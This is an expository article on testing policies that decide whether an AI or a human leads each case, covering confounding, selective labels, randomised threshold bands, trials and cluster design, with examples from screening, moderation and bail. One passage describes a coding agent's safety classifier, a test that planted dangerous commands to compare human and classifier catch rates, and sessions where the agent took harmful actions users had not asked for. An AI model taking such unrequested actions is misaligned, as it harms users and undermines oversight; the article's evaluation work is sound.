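# Testing human-AI handover policies: randomised threshold bands, simulator A/B tests and field pilots

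## Why past records cannot show who should lead

A handover policy is a rule that determines, for each case, whether an AI or a human leads. Whoever leads makes the decision that takes effect. If a radiologist looks at an AI's markings on a scan and then signs the report, the case is human-led with AI advice. If the clinic files the AI's "nothing found" result without a radiologist looking at the scan, the case is AI-led. Most handover policies use a score, usually the AI's confidence or its estimate of the risk, and the lead passes from human to AI at a chosen threshold. Machine-learning researchers study the same arrangement under the name "learning to defer".

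A screening clinic might let the AI clear the scans with the lowest estimated risk and have radiologists read the rest. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online platform checking for hate speech, where software might rule on most posts and human moderators take a small share. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command. In its "auto mode", a classifier instead checks each action, lets the safe ones run and blocks the risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving by hand.

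Organisations that run such policies usually have thousands of past cases on file, with a note of who led each one and how it turned out. Looking up how often each party was right in those cases won't show whether the threshold is set correctly, however many cases there are.

### Two results per case, one of them seen

Every case has two potential outcomes: the result if the AI leads and the result if a human leads. The effect of human leadership on that case is the difference between them. In the notation of Palomba and colleagues, G is 1 when the human leads and 0 when the AI does, T(1) and T(0) are the two potential outcomes, and the file contains

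T = G × T(1) + (1 − G) × T(0).

One of the two terms is always zero, so the file normally holds one potential outcome per case and never the other. (The notation also assumes that who leads one case has no bearing on the result of another; statisticians call a breach of this interference.)

Since nobody can compare the two outcomes within a case, analysts compare averages between groups of cases, which works if the groups are alike. Confounding is a difference between AI-led and human-led cases, other than who led, that also affects the outcome. A handover policy produces confounding because it is meant to give the AI and humans different kinds of cases.

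Take 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. The policy sends the easy ones to the AI and the hard ones to humans.

| Kind of case | Number | Who led | AI right if it leads | Humans right if they lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | AI | 96% (on file) | 98% (not on file) |
| Hard | 200 | Humans | 70% (not on file) | 85% (on file) |

The humans are better than the AI on both kinds of case, by 2 points on the easy ones and 15 on the hard ones. But a manager who looks only at the overall records will see the AI right 96% of the time and the humans right 85% of the time, and will naturally conclude that the AI is 11 points better and should get more of the work. The present policy gets 938 cases right (768 by the AI, 170 by the humans). Giving everything to the AI would cut that to 908, while giving everything to the humans would raise it to 954.

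The policy may still be reasonable. Humans would have to take on 800 more cases to prevent 16 more errors, or 50 cases per error, and a clinic short of radiologists might reasonably decide against that. But to make that decision, the clinic needs to know how many errors the change would prevent, and it can't work that out from its past records.

### Why adjustment does not rescue the comparison

Analysts usually deal with confounding by adjustment. They group the cases by whatever made the AI-led and human-led sets different, compare the two within each group, and average the differences. Here they would group by difficulty, but the AI led all 800 easy cases and humans led all 200 hard ones, so neither group has both kinds of case to compare.

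Past records lack overlap, the condition that cases with the same score have some chance of being led by either party. The probability that a human leads, given the score, must be strictly between 0 and 1, but a hard threshold makes it exactly 0 for easy cases and exactly 1 for hard ones. Some adjustment methods weight each human-led case by one over its probability of being human-led. For easy cases, that means dividing by zero, and there are no human-led cases to weight. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extending a line from the hard cases, where humans led, to the easy cases, where they never did, so the estimate comes from the analyst's choice of line.

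Humans might get anything from none to all of the 800 easy cases right, so the records are compatible with an all-human accuracy anywhere between 17% and 97%. For the AI alone, the range is 76.8% to 96.8%. If the humans' true accuracy on easy cases were 90% and the AI's on hard cases were 88%, the AI would be better on both kinds, and the records would be the same as they are now. Even a million cases under the same rule would not show how humans do on easy cases or how the AI does on hard ones.

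Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, prove a version of this for AI systems that may decline to answer. They distinguish the selective score, which is accuracy on the cases the AI answers (96% in the example), from the counterfactual score, which is the accuracy it would have had if it had had to answer every case (90.8%). Nobody can recover the counterfactual score if the AI declines by a fixed rule, because its hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. The score can be estimated if every case has at least a small probability of being answered. Choe and colleagues suggest that safety-critical work may need a policy that imposes this probability. Palomba and colleagues call it "impractical" to assume that handovers in deferring systems involve chance. Where the AI's answers on handed-over cases are unavailable, they use regression discontinuity,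 which compares cases just above and just below a fixed threshold.

One of the two empty cells is often easy to fill. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that an analyst can run an AI on old cases after the fact but cannot do the same with a person. Running the AI on the 200 hard cases would show that it gets 140 right against the humans' 170, a difference of 15 percentage points. This comparison is worth making even when the answer seems obvious. When Palomba and colleagues made it on five datasets, handing cases to humans generally helped, but on a set of galaxy images the humans did worse than the AI on the handed-over cases at most thresholds.

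The other cell, humans on easy cases, has no data. A clinic could ask radiologists to read the 800 old scans now, but that would be a new study under artificial conditions, with readers who know that no patient is waiting for the result.

### Overrides bring overlap and confounding together

Real files are less tidy than the example, because people take cases back from the AI. In a bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges went against the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Overrides like these can supply the missing comparison under a condition set out in *Mind the Gap* (2023). An algorithm's recommendations have no overlap, since the same inputs always give the same recommendation. The human decisions that follow do vary, and that variation is enough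 if the recorded facts account for it, though this condition is hard to meet.

Suppose the humans in the example are allowed to take easy cases from the AI, and they take 40 of the 800. They choose these 40 because something looks off, perhaps a smudge on the scan or a phrase that regulars on a forum would recognise as a slur, and the score doesn't include any of this. Say the humans get 32 of the 40 right, where the AI would have got 20. The AI gets 748 of the other 760 right, so its accuracy across all 800 easy cases would have been 96%, as before.

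With overlap at least partly restored, the analyst can now adjust. Among easy cases, the AI-led ones came out right 98.4% of the time and the human-led ones 80%. The AI therefore appears to be about 18 points better on easy cases, but humans are actually 2 points better on easy cases as a whole and 30 points better on the ones they took. The adjusted answer is further from the truth than the unadjusted one was.

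Past records can also make human leadership look better than it is, if reviewers mostly take over cases they find simple. Nor can we assume that people override for good reasons. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence from Kentucky that judges were more likely to override low-risk scores when the defendant was Black. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects findings from several US jurisdictions where judges often overrode recommendations to release, and argues that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong. An analyst who knew the direction of the bias could treat the estimate as a floor or a ceiling, but with overrides, analysts usually have to guess the direction.

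Past records tend to fail in one of two ways. If the score alone decided who led, the records contain everything behind the choice, but the cases people led do not overlap with those the AI led. If people had a say, there may be some overlap, but their reasons are mostly unrecorded. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) makes the second point more generally: when decision rules are learned from past human decisions, the assumption that no unrecorded factor drove those decisions may rarely hold.

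Current data on the coding agent illustrate the problem. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The company offers this as evidence that its own product is safer, and it may well be, but the comparison has the same structure as 96% against 85% because users picked the mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, notes that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Experienced users probably also set different tasks and write clearer instructions. The gap overstates auto mode's benefit if people keep manual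 approval for their riskiest work, and understates it if they switch to auto mode for long and ambitious jobs. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and flagging may not work equally well in both modes.

### When the decision hides the outcome

So far, every case in the file has had a right-or-wrong verdict. Often some verdicts are missing, because the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. If the judge detains the defendant, the file cannot show whether detention was necessary.

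The same thing happens in child welfare. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of foster-care placement, which agencies see only for the reports they choose to investigate. In the clinic, too, if the AI clears a scan and nobody orders further tests, a missed cancer may surface years later or never. On the platform, a post that a moderator removes can no longer draw complaints.

Running the AI on old cases does not solve this problem, because it shows what the AI would have decided but not what would have happened as a result. D'Amour describes encountering this at a microlending company where human loan officers had made all the decisions. If the AI predicted default on a loan that an officer had approved, he could check the prediction against the repayment data. But if the AI would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check.

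Put numbers on it. Officers receive 1,000 applications and refuse 300, and the AI would have approved 100 of those 300. If all 100 applicants would have defaulted, the AI makes 100 more errors than the officers on this group. If all 100 would have repaid, it makes 100 fewer. The difference between the two error rates is therefore uncertain by 20 percentage points, before any allowance for sampling error. In general, as D'Amour works out from the results of Ben-Michael and colleagues, the width of the uncertainty is

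(1 + ℓ) × Pr(human refuses, AI approves),

where ℓ is the cost of wrongly refusing someone relative to the cost of wrongly approving someone. With equal costs ℓ is 1, which gives 2 × 10%. The more often the AI would approve people whom the officers refuse, the less the old data can say about it, and those approvals may be the main reason for wanting the AI at all.

Selective labels also undermine the standard corrections. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that these corrections need every case to have had a real chance of getting a label, and that applicants of a kind experts consistently refuse have no such chance. This is the overlap problem again, and it remains in the newest work. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming strict overlap and no hidden reasons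 behind the selection, and otherwise gives a range.

Past records can be informative in one situation, when chance partly determined who made each decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method that uses differences between human decision-makers. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, the lenient judges' files contain outcomes for the sort of defendant whom a strict judge would have detained. A fixed threshold in a handover policy removes chance from the choice of who leads, so randomness has to be introduced deliberately.

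### Three ways to put chance back

A randomised threshold band does this inside the policy. Statisticians call it a tie-breaker design. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) gives the simplest form, which replaces the single threshold t with two, t − Δ and t + Δ. The AI leads cases above the upper threshold, a human leads cases below the lower one, and the choice is random for cases in between. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) mentions an early use outside AI, in which a university offered remedial English to incoming students based on their school results. If the band in the 1,000-case example included 100 easy and 100 hard cases, a fair coin would put about 50 cases in each of the table's four cells. The AI would still lead the other 700 easy cases, so how humans would do on them would remain unknown.

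A simulator A/B test compares two policies in an artificial setting, where mistakes harm nobody. With human participants, it randomises which policy each participant works under. Since the stakes are artificial, the experimenter can have humans lead even the easiest cases, which a live service might refuse to pay for. Some simulator studies don't need to randomise cases, because the human and the AI can face the same ones. In one, Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89% of them, a gap that differences between cases can't explain. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and were not working on their own projects, so they may have guarded the codebase less carefully than its owner would.

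A field pilot tries a policy in live work for a limited time. A randomised pilot randomly assigns single cases or whole groups, such as clinic days or sites, to the new policy or to current practice; assigning whole groups is called cluster randomisation. Without random assignment, the results can be confounded as described above, because the sites that volunteer for a new policy are rarely typical. Even a randomised pilot provides evidence about who should lead only for cases where the two policies assign different leaders. If both send the 700 easiest cases to the AI, the pilot will produce no human-led results for those cases, however long it runs.

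## Setting the comparison, the unit and the outcome

Before a clinic chooses between a randomised threshold band, a simulator A/B test and a field pilot, it has to decide which arrangements to compare, what quantity to estimate, what to randomise (cases, radiologists, shifts or sites) and how to tell whether the radiologist or the AI was right. All three designs depend on these decisions, and collecting more data won't correct a bad decision.

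### Three arms rather than two

A trial could have three arms: the AI leads the case, a human leads it without AI advice, or a human leads it with AI advice. If a clinic's radiologists see the AI's markings on the scans they read, the alternative to an AI-led scan is a radiologist with those markings, and a trial against unaided radiologists would test an arrangement the clinic doesn't use.

Leaving out a comparison arm can change a trial's conclusion. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a human-AI workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed 8,723 readings in six settings, from two studies in which clinicians judged the same chest X-rays or suspected melanomas with and without AI support. Each reading scored 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the disease was present and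 0 if not. In all six settings, clinicians with AI support scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone, though in two settings the gain over clinicians alone could have been due to chance. In one melanoma setting, AI support raised the clinicians' score by 0.084, but they still scored 0.021 below the AI. A trial that compared only clinicians with and without AI support would have found that the support helped, but not that the AI scored higher alone.

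The ranking can also be reversed. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, cited by Khosravi and Huo, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, humans alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. All of these figures are averages over every case. An AI that performs better on average may still perform worse at low scores, so a handover policy should be based on a comparison at each score.

The comparison in which the human-AI workflow has the smallest advantage sets the size of the study. In Khosravi and Huo's analysis, the number of cases needed to establish a gain is proportional to σ²/(Δ − δ)², where Δ is the true gain, δ is the smallest gain worth having, and σ² is the variance of the gain measured on a single case. If δ is zero and the variances are equal, establishing a 2-point advantage over the AI takes 16 times as many cases as establishing an 8-point advantage over the human.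 Because the workflow has to pass both tests, the analyst doesn't need the usual statistical correction for running two.

Sometimes the law rules out an AI-led arm. The Dane County bail trial randomised only whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, and the judge always made the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing it did not change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. They also had the algorithm's recommendation for every case, so they could calculate bounds on how it would have performed alone. For failure to appear and for new violent crime, the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge.

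"Human alone" also needs a careful definition, because people now have their own AI tools. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI in medical consultations, gave each of 101 physicians six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a supplied chat assistant, and two with any resource they liked. The main analysis counted each answer under its randomly assigned condition, whatever the physician then did. Another analysis counted an answer as AI-assisted if the physician had sent the assistant at least one message or reported using another AI tool. This is closer to what happened, but it reintroduces confounding because physicians chose when to use the AI, perhaps on the cases they found hardest.

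### From one score to a whole threshold

Let S be a case's score, here the AI's confidence. The AI leads when S is at or above the threshold t. T(0) is still the result if the AI leads, and T(1) the result if a human leads. Each equals 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Let a(s) be the average of T(0) among cases with score s, and h(s) the average of T(1) among the same cases. The effect of human leadership at that score is h(s) − a(s).

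The value of a whole threshold is

V(t) = E[1{S ≥ t} × T(0) + 1{S < t} × T(1)].

E is the average over all incoming cases, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. V(t) is therefore the share of all cases that have a correct outcome when the AI leads at or above t and humans lead below it.

If we split the 800 easy cases in the 1,000-case example into four groups of 200 by confidence, accuracy across the groups still averages 96% for the AI and 98% for the humans.

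| AI's confidence | AI right if it leads | Humans right if they lead | Human advantage | Cases right if humans lead this group and all lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (the hard cases) | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 938 |
| Second | 91% | 97% | 6 points | 950 |
| Middle | 96% | 98% | 2 points | 954 |
| Fourth | 98% | 98.5% | 0.5 points | 955 |
| Highest | 99% | 98.5% | −0.5 points | 954 |

On accuracy alone, the best threshold leaves the AI only the top group. But human time costs money, so the clinic should subtract the cost of each arrangement:

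N(t) = V(t) − c_A × Pr(S ≥ t) − c_H × Pr(S < t).

Here c_A and c_H are the costs of having the AI or a human lead one case, in the same units as the outcome. If the clinic would have its radiologists lead up to 25 extra cases to prevent one error, c_H − c_A is 1/25, or 4 percentage points.

Raising t slightly gives humans the cases whose scores lie right at t. Each of these cases gains h(t) − a(t) on average and costs c_H − c_A more. It pays to keep raising t as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best threshold lies where

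h(t) − a(t) = c_H − c_A.

In the table, that is the boundary between the second group (6 points) and the middle one (2 points). Moving all 800 easy cases to humans would add 50 human cases per error prevented, which looked like too much work for the benefit. But that figure is an average, and the second group would take only about 17 cases per error prevented. The middle group would take 50 and the fourth 200, while in the top group humans would add an error.

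Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove more generally that, for any fixed model, the best policy gives a case to a human when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than some cut-off. (Unlike a plain right-or-wrong score, a loss can count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.) The cut-off is zero when there is enough human capacity. Otherwise, it rises until the cases above it fit the share that humans can take. A clinic with two radiologists and no budget for a third therefore has an implicit value of c_H − c_A.

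The theorem puts the threshold on the difference in losses, whereas a typical handover policy puts it on the AI's confidence. Both give the same policy if the human advantage shrinks steadily as confidence rises. If the AI is confidently wrong about some kind of scan, the human advantage may grow again at high confidence. The condition can then hold at several thresholds, some of which will be worse than any nearby threshold.

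To compare two thresholds, t and a higher t′, the analyst needs only the cases in between:

V(t′) − V(t) = E[1{t ≤ S < t′} × (T(1) − T(0))].

An organisation may instead want the effect of deploying the whole package, which is the average outcome with the policy, screens, training and new rota in place minus the average outcome under current practice. V(t) gives only part of that effect, because its formula holds only if humans perform equally well on a given case wherever the threshold lies.

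### Moving the threshold changes the humans' work

Moving the threshold causes interference because it changes which cases humans see, how many they see and how alert they are. The human result at score s therefore depends on the threshold t, so h(s) becomes h(s; t). Raising t gives humans new cases and also changes their accuracy on all the cases they already led. A trial that randomises single cases around a fixed threshold measures the gain on the new cases but not the change on the old ones.

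In the example, giving humans the second group doubles their caseload from 200 to 400 and gets 12 more cases right. If the extra work lowers their accuracy on the hard cases from 85% to 79%, they get 12 fewer of those right and the net gain is zero. Adding up single-case effects would still show a gain of 12.

There is direct evidence that the mix of cases affects radiologists' decisions. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists reread 758 old mammograms, half from women who turned out to have cancer. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. The study's radiologists, reading without AI, recalled 81% of those with cancer and cleared only 67% of the healthy. They had not been told the proportion of cancers, but Al-Bazzaz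 and colleagues think they gradually noticed it and unintentionally became more likely to flag a scan. The shift would probably be smaller in practice, because the study's radiologists also had no earlier scans for comparison and their list contained a far higher proportion of cancers than triage would leave in a screening clinic. Still, an AI that clears low-risk scans does raise the proportion of cancers among those that remain.

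The effect on workload isn't proportional to the number of cases either. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports mean reading times of 39 seconds for scans the AI tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the rest. Scans tagged as normal made up 56.7% of the total but, on those averages, only about 43% of the reading time. Reducing work at one stage can also add work at another. In one study summarised in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader halved the initial human reads at both thresholds tested. However, the number of scans sent to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements, rose by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at the other, which was set to raise fewer false alarms.

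Waiting times are even less proportional to workload. In the simplest queueing model, if a moderator can handle 10 posts an hour and 8 arrive per hour, each post takes an average of 30 minutes to clear, including the wait. If 9 arrive per hour, the average is an hour. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) uses a queueing model to show that adding users without adding staff can shrink an intervention's effect nonlinearly. A pilot that sends a few extra cases to humans with time to spare may therefore overstate the full policy's benefit. The paper proposes choosing the number of users and the staffing together, using a rule from queueing theory that adds spare capacity in proportion to the square root of the workload.

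### When people respond to the experiment itself

People also adjust to the AI, and how they adjust depends partly on the experiment. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendation on some cases. When the recommendation differs from what the judge would have done alone, the judge follows it with probability J. Earlier work mostly treats J as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let J rise with the share of past cases that came with a recommendation, fall as the judge sees more high-risk warnings than anyone could act on, or fall as the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes.

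In the exposure version, J = b + k × (share of past cases with a recommendation). Suppose b is 0.3, k is 0.4, and the detention rate would rise by 20 points if judges always followed the algorithm. If two judges each get recommendations on a random half of their cases, J settles at 0.5 and the trial shows a 10-point effect. If one judge gets them on every case and the other on none, J for the first judge is 0.7 and the trial shows a 14-point effect. A court that adopted the tool for every case would also have a 14-point rise, so randomising case by case understates the effect. In the version where warnings overload the judge, randomising case by case overstates it.

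Raji and Liu also ran simulated judges on the Dane County data. Changing how much exposure each judge had altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. When the algorithm recommended detention at a lower risk score, the simulated judges saw more such recommendations and the measured effect on their decisions fell. These results show how large the problem would be if judges behaved as modelled, but don't show that real judges do. The original analysis of the trial tested for spillover between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with recommendations the same, so it couldn't have detected an effect of that share.

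Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the immediate effect of AI advice from the effects that build up with repeated use. The immediate effect is the change when someone gets the advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change when they have also had it on every earlier case. The two add up to the global effect, which compares always having advice with never having it. If the immediate effect is +5 points and the habituation effect is −7, the global effect is −2, and a trial that stops after each person's first case would make a harmful tool look beneficial. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. A negative value means that having the advice has made people worse at the job, which would be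 a serious problem for a policy that hands them the cases the AI can't do.

A review covered 274 randomised trials of AI advice published from January 2023 to June 2026. Every trial gave at least some participants advice more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether repetition changed the effect. The unit of randomisation was the decision-maker in 189 trials, the single decision in 52 and a group of decision-makers in 11. An AI research tool extracted these details and one author corrected them, changing 64 entries on the unit of randomisation alone, so the counts may not be exact.

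Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge", in which some people have the AI's advice throughout, some never have it, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. This design allows unbiased estimates of all four effects, but randomising case by case does not if habits build up. In one of their models, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. Suppose full exposure raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, the AI is right 90% of the time, and half the cases come with advice. By their formula, a long trial randomised case by case would then understate the global effect by 8 percentage points.

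The drawback of the double wedge is that it splits participants into many small groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of that model, it had less total error for the global effect than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 decision-makers, or about 833 if the build-up was half as strong. The median trial in their review had 89. If a team that small needs only the global effect, it will usually do better to assign each person to always or never have the advice, which Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge is more efficient for that purpose.

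### What chance should assign

Ideally, the unit of randomisation is large enough to contain the interference. Single cases are the easiest unit to randomise, and they work well when one case has little effect on the next. Randomising by decision-maker contains the effects of personal habits and trust, but not effects that spread through a shared queue. For example, if the AI takes over one radiologist's scans, that radiologist has time to help with everyone else's.

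Assigning whole shifts changes the case mix and workload for everyone on duty at once, so some designs draw a new threshold for each shift. The EDITH trial of AI in breast screening assigns whole clinic days. However, staff work many shifts and carry habits from one to the next. Assigning whole sites also contains most of this carry-over. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning clusters or sites when colleagues influence each other's opinion of the AI or compete for scarce resources such as intensive-care beds. But trials rarely have many sites, and with only six, random assignment can easily put the three best hospitals in the same arm.

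Larger units also cost precision, because cases in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. The standard measure of this cost is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters rather than within them. With 60 scans in a clinic day and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.01 = 1.59. A trial that would need 10,000 scans if it assigned them singly needs 15,900, or 265 clinic days. An analyst who ignores the clustering will report a standard error about 21% too small.

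Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when clusters are large, because the formula multiplies it by the size of the cluster. If the correlation within sites were also 0.01, with 6,000 scans per site, the design effect would be about 61, and the same trial would need roughly 100 sites. Collecting more scans at the same few sites would barely help. Nobody knows ρ precisely in advance, so it makes sense to plan for a range of values. At 0.05, for example, the design effect for clinic days is 3.95.

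### Deciding who was right

The trial needs a reference standard, a record of the right answer that comes from neither the AI nor the humans being compared. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a regional cancer registry based on pathology, and counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within two years of the scan.

Grading the AI against the human decisions already on file counts every human decision as right, so the AI can at best tie, and even a perfect AI would look worse if the humans had made any errors. In the 200 hard cases, humans are right 85% of the time and the AI 70%. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, the AI agrees with the humans on 64% of these cases (both right on 59.5%, both wrong on 4.5%), so a 15-point human advantage looks like 36 points. In the group where the AI is most confident, it is half a point more accurate than the humans but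 would appear about 2.5 points less accurate. A threshold chosen this way sends too many cases to humans.

In the mammogram study, the original radiologists recalled 232 of the 379 women with cancer, and the study's radiologists, without AI, recalled 307. So at least 75 of those 307 were women the original radiologists had not recalled. Grading against the original decisions would count these correct recalls as false alarms.

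Using the average opinion of several experts as the human arm causes a subtler error, because each post on the platform goes to a single moderator. Okati and colleagues show that replacing individual human predictions with their mean gives a biased estimate of the loss wherever experts disagree. With squared error, the mean leaves out the spread between experts, so the human arm looks more accurate than the moderator who will review the post.

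Whoever grades the outcomes should not know who led the case or what the AI's output was. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists reread scans with AI information, six weeks after reading them without it, they switched from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive 6 times. In 57 of the 168 switches, the woman had cancer. Ordinary inconsistency between readings may explain some switches, but it wouldn't explain such a lopsided split. Experts who settle disputed cases with the AI's output on the screen would presumably be influenced too, and the AI would then be scored as correct because they had followed it.

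The people affected by the decisions can also distort the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that arrestees don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. If a judge mentions the risk score in court, the arrestee may behave differently as a result, and the analyst can no longer attribute the whole difference in outcomes to the judge's decision.

Both arms need the same follow-up, because recalled women get further tests and women whom the AI clears do not. A registry with a fixed follow-up period solves this. Radiologists can catch some of the AI's misses sooner by reading a random sample of the scans it cleared, without knowing that it cleared them. Waiting for the registry can also be a problem, because after two years the clinic may be using a different AI.

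## Randomising who leads within a band of scores

Suppose a moderation platform handles 10,000 posts a month. The AI rules on the 5,000 posts it is most confident about, and human moderators rule on the other 5,000. To test whether the confidence threshold between the two groups is in the right place, the platform could run a randomised threshold band on the 2,000 posts whose scores are closest to it, 1,000 on each side. For a month or two, the platform would randomly assign either the AI or a moderator to lead on each of those posts, and handle the other 8,000 as usual.

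### Setting up the band

Most ways of spoiling this experiment involve someone making a choice after learning who will lead a case, so the platform has to settle as much as possible beforehand. It saves each post's score and the version of the AI that produced it before randomly choosing who leads. If moderators could rerun the AI afterwards, they could move a post into or out of the band to get the leader they preferred.

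The band should contain every threshold that the platform might adopt, because the draw gives no evidence about thresholds outside it. The platform excludes posts in the band if it already knows that one of the two leaders would be unsafe, such as posts in a language the AI handles badly or suicide threats that need trained staff. Software has to apply these exclusions before the draw. If moderators could exclude a post after seeing that the AI would lead it, they would tend to remove the hardest posts from the AI's group while keeping similar posts in their own. Excluded posts keep their usual leader, and the results don't apply to them.

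The software then randomly picks the leader and logs both the result and the probability that the AI would lead. It logs the probability even when this is always 50%, because if the platform later changes the band, it will need each post's probability to pool the old and new data.

Moderators can still take over a post from the AI if leaving the decision to it would be dangerous. The platform records each override and the reason for it, but the main analysis compares posts by the leader the software assigned, even if someone else made the decision. Dropping the overridden posts would bring back the confounding that overrides cause in past records. The platform should also decide in advance how many posts to include, since stopping as soon as a difference appears leads to false alarms.

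### A coin toss or a moving threshold

The simplest version tosses a fair coin for each case in the band. Another version draws a fresh threshold for each case, with every value between the band's lower end a and its upper end b equally likely, and then applies the normal rule. The AI leads a case with score s if the drawn threshold is at or below s, which has probability

(s − a)/(b − a).

If the band runs from 0.70 to 0.90, the AI has a 25% chance of leading a post with a score of 0.75 and a 75% chance at 0.85. Staff may find this easier to accept than a coin toss, because the AI is still more likely to lead the posts it is more confident about.

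Neither version shows how moving the threshold affects the moderators' work, because both give them roughly the same workload every day. A third version draws one threshold at random for each shift. With 60 shifts a month, moderators would lead about 67 posts on a shift with the lowest threshold and about 100 on a shift with the highest. Posts below the band provide a direct check for interference, because moderators lead them on every shift. If moderators make more errors on these posts when the threshold is high, the heavier workload is probably the reason.

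Like any design that assigns whole shifts, this version gives less precise estimates because of the design effect, and it misses habits that take months to form. The platform also has to roster enough moderators for the busiest shifts.

### How much precision the band adds

A fixed threshold also allows an estimate, through regression discontinuity. Owen and Varian (2020), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much more precise a randomised band makes that estimate. They rank the cases by score and rescale the ranks to run evenly from −1 to 1, with the threshold at 0. A coin toss assigns the cases between −D and D, so D is also the share of cases randomised.

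The analyst fits two straight lines, one for each leader:

Y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + β₃xz + ε.

Y is the outcome, x is the rank, z is +1 if the AI leads and −1 if a human does, and ε is random noise with constant variance σ². The difference between the AI and a human at rank x is 2(β₂ + β₃x).

With a fixed threshold, x and z are closely correlated, since the AI leads every high-ranked case and no low-ranked one. The regression then has difficulty separating the effect of the leader from the effect of the score. The average of x times z measures the problem. Randomised cases add nothing to this average, because z is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so only the cases outside the band count:

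φ = (1 − D²)/2.

The variance of x is 1/3, which makes the squared correlation between x and z equal to 3φ². For N cases, least squares gives the estimate of β₂ a variance of

σ²/[N(1 − 3φ²)],

and the estimate of β₃ has three times that variance. Substituting for φ,

1 − 3φ² = [1 + 3D²(2 − D²)]/4.

With a fixed threshold D is 0 and this equals 1/4. Dividing by 1/4 gives the efficiency of the band relative to a fixed threshold:

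1 + 3D²(2 − D²).

An efficiency of 2 means the band needs half as many cases for the same precision. The first results column below comes from this formula, and the next two come from Owen and Varian's formulas for other conditions.

| Share randomised (D) | Efficiency: straight lines, evenly spread scores | Efficiency: straight lines, bell-shaped scores | Efficiency at the threshold: curved lines, evenly spread scores | Extra errors per 10,000 cases |
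|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 1.64 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.75 | 4.0 | 250 |

The figure of 1.24 for a 20% band is low because the formula assumes that both lines are straight over the whole range of scores, so even posts far from the threshold help to estimate the effect there. If the lines can curve (the fourth column uses quadratics), distant posts help much less, and the same band is 2.3 times as efficient as a fixed threshold. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* doesn't assume any particular shape and finds that, in large samples, a fixed threshold needs about 2.8 times as many cases to estimate the effect at the threshold equally well. Since the human advantage may shrink quickly at some scores and slowly at others, the larger figures are probably a better guide to how much a band helps.

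The last column gives the cost. Owen and Varian's straight-line model puts the expected loss from randomising, compared with a fixed threshold in the middle, at

Nβ₃D²/2.

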